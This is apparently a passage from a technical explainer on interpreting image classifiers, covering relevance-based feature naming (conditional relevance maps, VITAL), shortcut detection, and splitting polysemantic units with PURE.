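When a group of units passes the test on relevance scores, the network uses the group differently for different classes, and those differences contain information about the true labels that the relevance of the rest of the layer does not. This applies to the kind of inputs in the sample overall, not necessarily to any single input.

The test does not establish that the pattern causes the true answer, since the pattern may only accompany the real cause. It also does not show that the 240 units of the DNA network it left out are useless, because some may duplicate others and some may have effects too weak to detect in the sample. Finding out whether the network's output depends on a unit still requires switching that unit off.

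Shortcuts in photographs are a particular problem for this approach. In ImageNet, a Chinese watermark makes a carton more likely, so a feature map that responds to the watermark would probably pass a test on ImageNet photographs. Exposing the shortcut requires photographs in which watermarks and cartons are not correlated. CUTTIE allows this because its final test can use inputs unlike those that trained the network.

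The study covers only networks for DNA, with measured responses instead of class labels. The method should work for photographs in principle, but detecting real effects could be difficult with 512 correlated feature maps in a layer and about 1,300 photographs per class.

### From a relevant map to a name

A feature map with high relevance for "cat" could detect whiskers, fur or sofas. The only labels in the matrix are class names and column numbers, so any description of what the map detects has to come from the images.

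Achtibat and colleagues start by finding where in a photograph a map gets its evidence. They run the backward pass from the class score to the map's layer, set the relevance of all the other maps in that layer to zero and continue to the pixels. The result is a conditional relevance map. If *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the contribution of a lower unit *i* to a unit *j*, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is the total of all such contributions, the step below the chosen map *c* is:

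$$R_i = \sum_{j} \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j$$

Here *δ<sub>jc</sub>* is 1 if unit *j* belongs to map *c* and 0 otherwise. An ordinary heatmap adds up the evidence from all the maps. On a photograph of a dog, conditional heatmaps can show that one map's evidence comes from the coat and another's from the eyes.

Location alone is rarely enough to identify a feature, because evidence from the red stripe on a woodpecker's head might concern its colour, its shape or both. Achtibat and colleagues therefore search the dataset for the photographs on which a feature map has the highest relevance for a class, crop them to the important region and look for what they have in common. For map 274 in a late layer of VGG-16, the crops show fur.

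The older way to interpret a feature map is to collect the photographs that activate it most. These show what the map responds to, which can be broader than what the network uses it for. For the watermark filters described earlier, the photographs with the highest activation show white strokes in general, while those with the highest relevance show mainly written characters. Relevance also depends on the class being explained, so the same map can have a different set of most relevant photographs for each class.

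Tracing relevance one layer further down can make a feature map's name more precise. Achtibat and colleagues labelled one VGG-16 map "animal on branch". For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the map drew on lower-layer maps for horizontal wood, brown knobbly surfaces and bright feathers. The label therefore covers a combination of simpler patterns, and the map might also respond to feathers beside a fence.

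*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates a picture of what a unit detects instead of searching for one. Previous programs altered an image to maximise the unit's response, which often produced repetitive patterns that are hard to recognise. VITAL alters the image until the activations of earlier layers resemble those for real photographs, with each activation weighted by its relevance to the unit.

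The weighting helps leave out the background. For a ResNet-50 unit that detects ears, one earlier channel responded strongly to the ears and another to the background, but only the ears were relevant to the unit. Without the weighting, some of the background would appear in the generated picture, and a person might include it in the unit's name.

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether explanations like theirs help non-experts, with 25 people per method. They trained one network to use a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. With conditional relevance maps and example images, participants recognised the border's influence 89 per cent of the time and its lack of influence 73 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent.

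This is a clear advantage, but the participants knew which feature to look for. Naming an unknown feature is harder, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their own names are subjective. A name also describes only the few photographs at the top of a ranking. One way to test a name like "whiskers" is to collect new photographs with and without whiskers and check whether the supposed whisker map has much higher relevance for "cat" on those with whiskers. Painting over the whiskers in the same photographs would be a stricter test, because it would leave the rest of the cat unchanged.

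### Feature maps with more than one meaning

No single name fits a polysemantic feature map, which responds to several unrelated patterns. Such maps are not always easy to recognise. The uses of filter 361 mentioned earlier, from watermarks to puma whiskers, all involve thin pale lines, and that may be a good name for what it detects, even though the classes that use it have little in common.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found a ResNet unit that responds to both shaggy dogs and mazes, and another that responds to both lipstick and wild boar. In a relevance-score matrix, the column for the dog and maze unit could have high entries for several dog breeds and for "maze". A reader might wrongly conclude that the dog breeds and mazes share a visual feature.

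PURE separates the meanings by looking at what feeds the unit. It takes the 100 images that activate unit *k* most strongly and calculates how much each unit *i* in the layer below contributed:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

A lower unit's contribution is its activation *A<sub>i</sub>* times the gradient of the upper unit's activation *A<sub>k</sub>*. If dogs and mazes activate the upper unit through different lower units, their lists of contributions should form two clusters. The program finds the centre of each cluster, treats it as a separate "virtual" unit, and assigns a new image to the closer centre.

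One could use these assignments to split a column of the matrix in two. Suppose the original unit has an average relevance of 0.10 for a dog breed and 0.08 for "maze". If every dog image belongs to one cluster and every maze image to the other, the first new column has 0.10 for the dog breed and 0 for "maze", and the second has 0 and 0.08. The breadth falls from an effective 1.98 classes in the original column to 1 in each new column.

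Dreyer and colleagues measured how well PURE separates meanings by cropping the images to the part that mattered to the unit and comparing the crops using CLIP, a separate model that gives similar pictures similar codes. PURE's clusters were more distinct than clusters based on the activations of the unit's own layer, and nearly as distinct as those from a model that grouped the crops directly by appearance. The activation-based clusters were less distinct because activations reflect everything in the photograph. For a unit that detects vegetation on the horizon, for example, the activations also varied with whether the picture contained an aeroplane or a boat.

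Like other clustering methods, PURE will split any unit in two if told to. Some of the units that Dreyer and colleagues examined had only one meaning, such as coral or parallel lines, and splitting those would add columns without adding information. The method also uses only the 100 most activating images, so it ignores weaker responses. No human judges checked whether the new units were easier to understand.

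Polysemantic units may be less common than researchers once thought. Cammarata argues this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as do Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Apart from Cammarata's work on improved versions of InceptionV1, their evidence comes mainly from language models, so it does not settle how many columns of a VGG-16 matrix have a single meaning.
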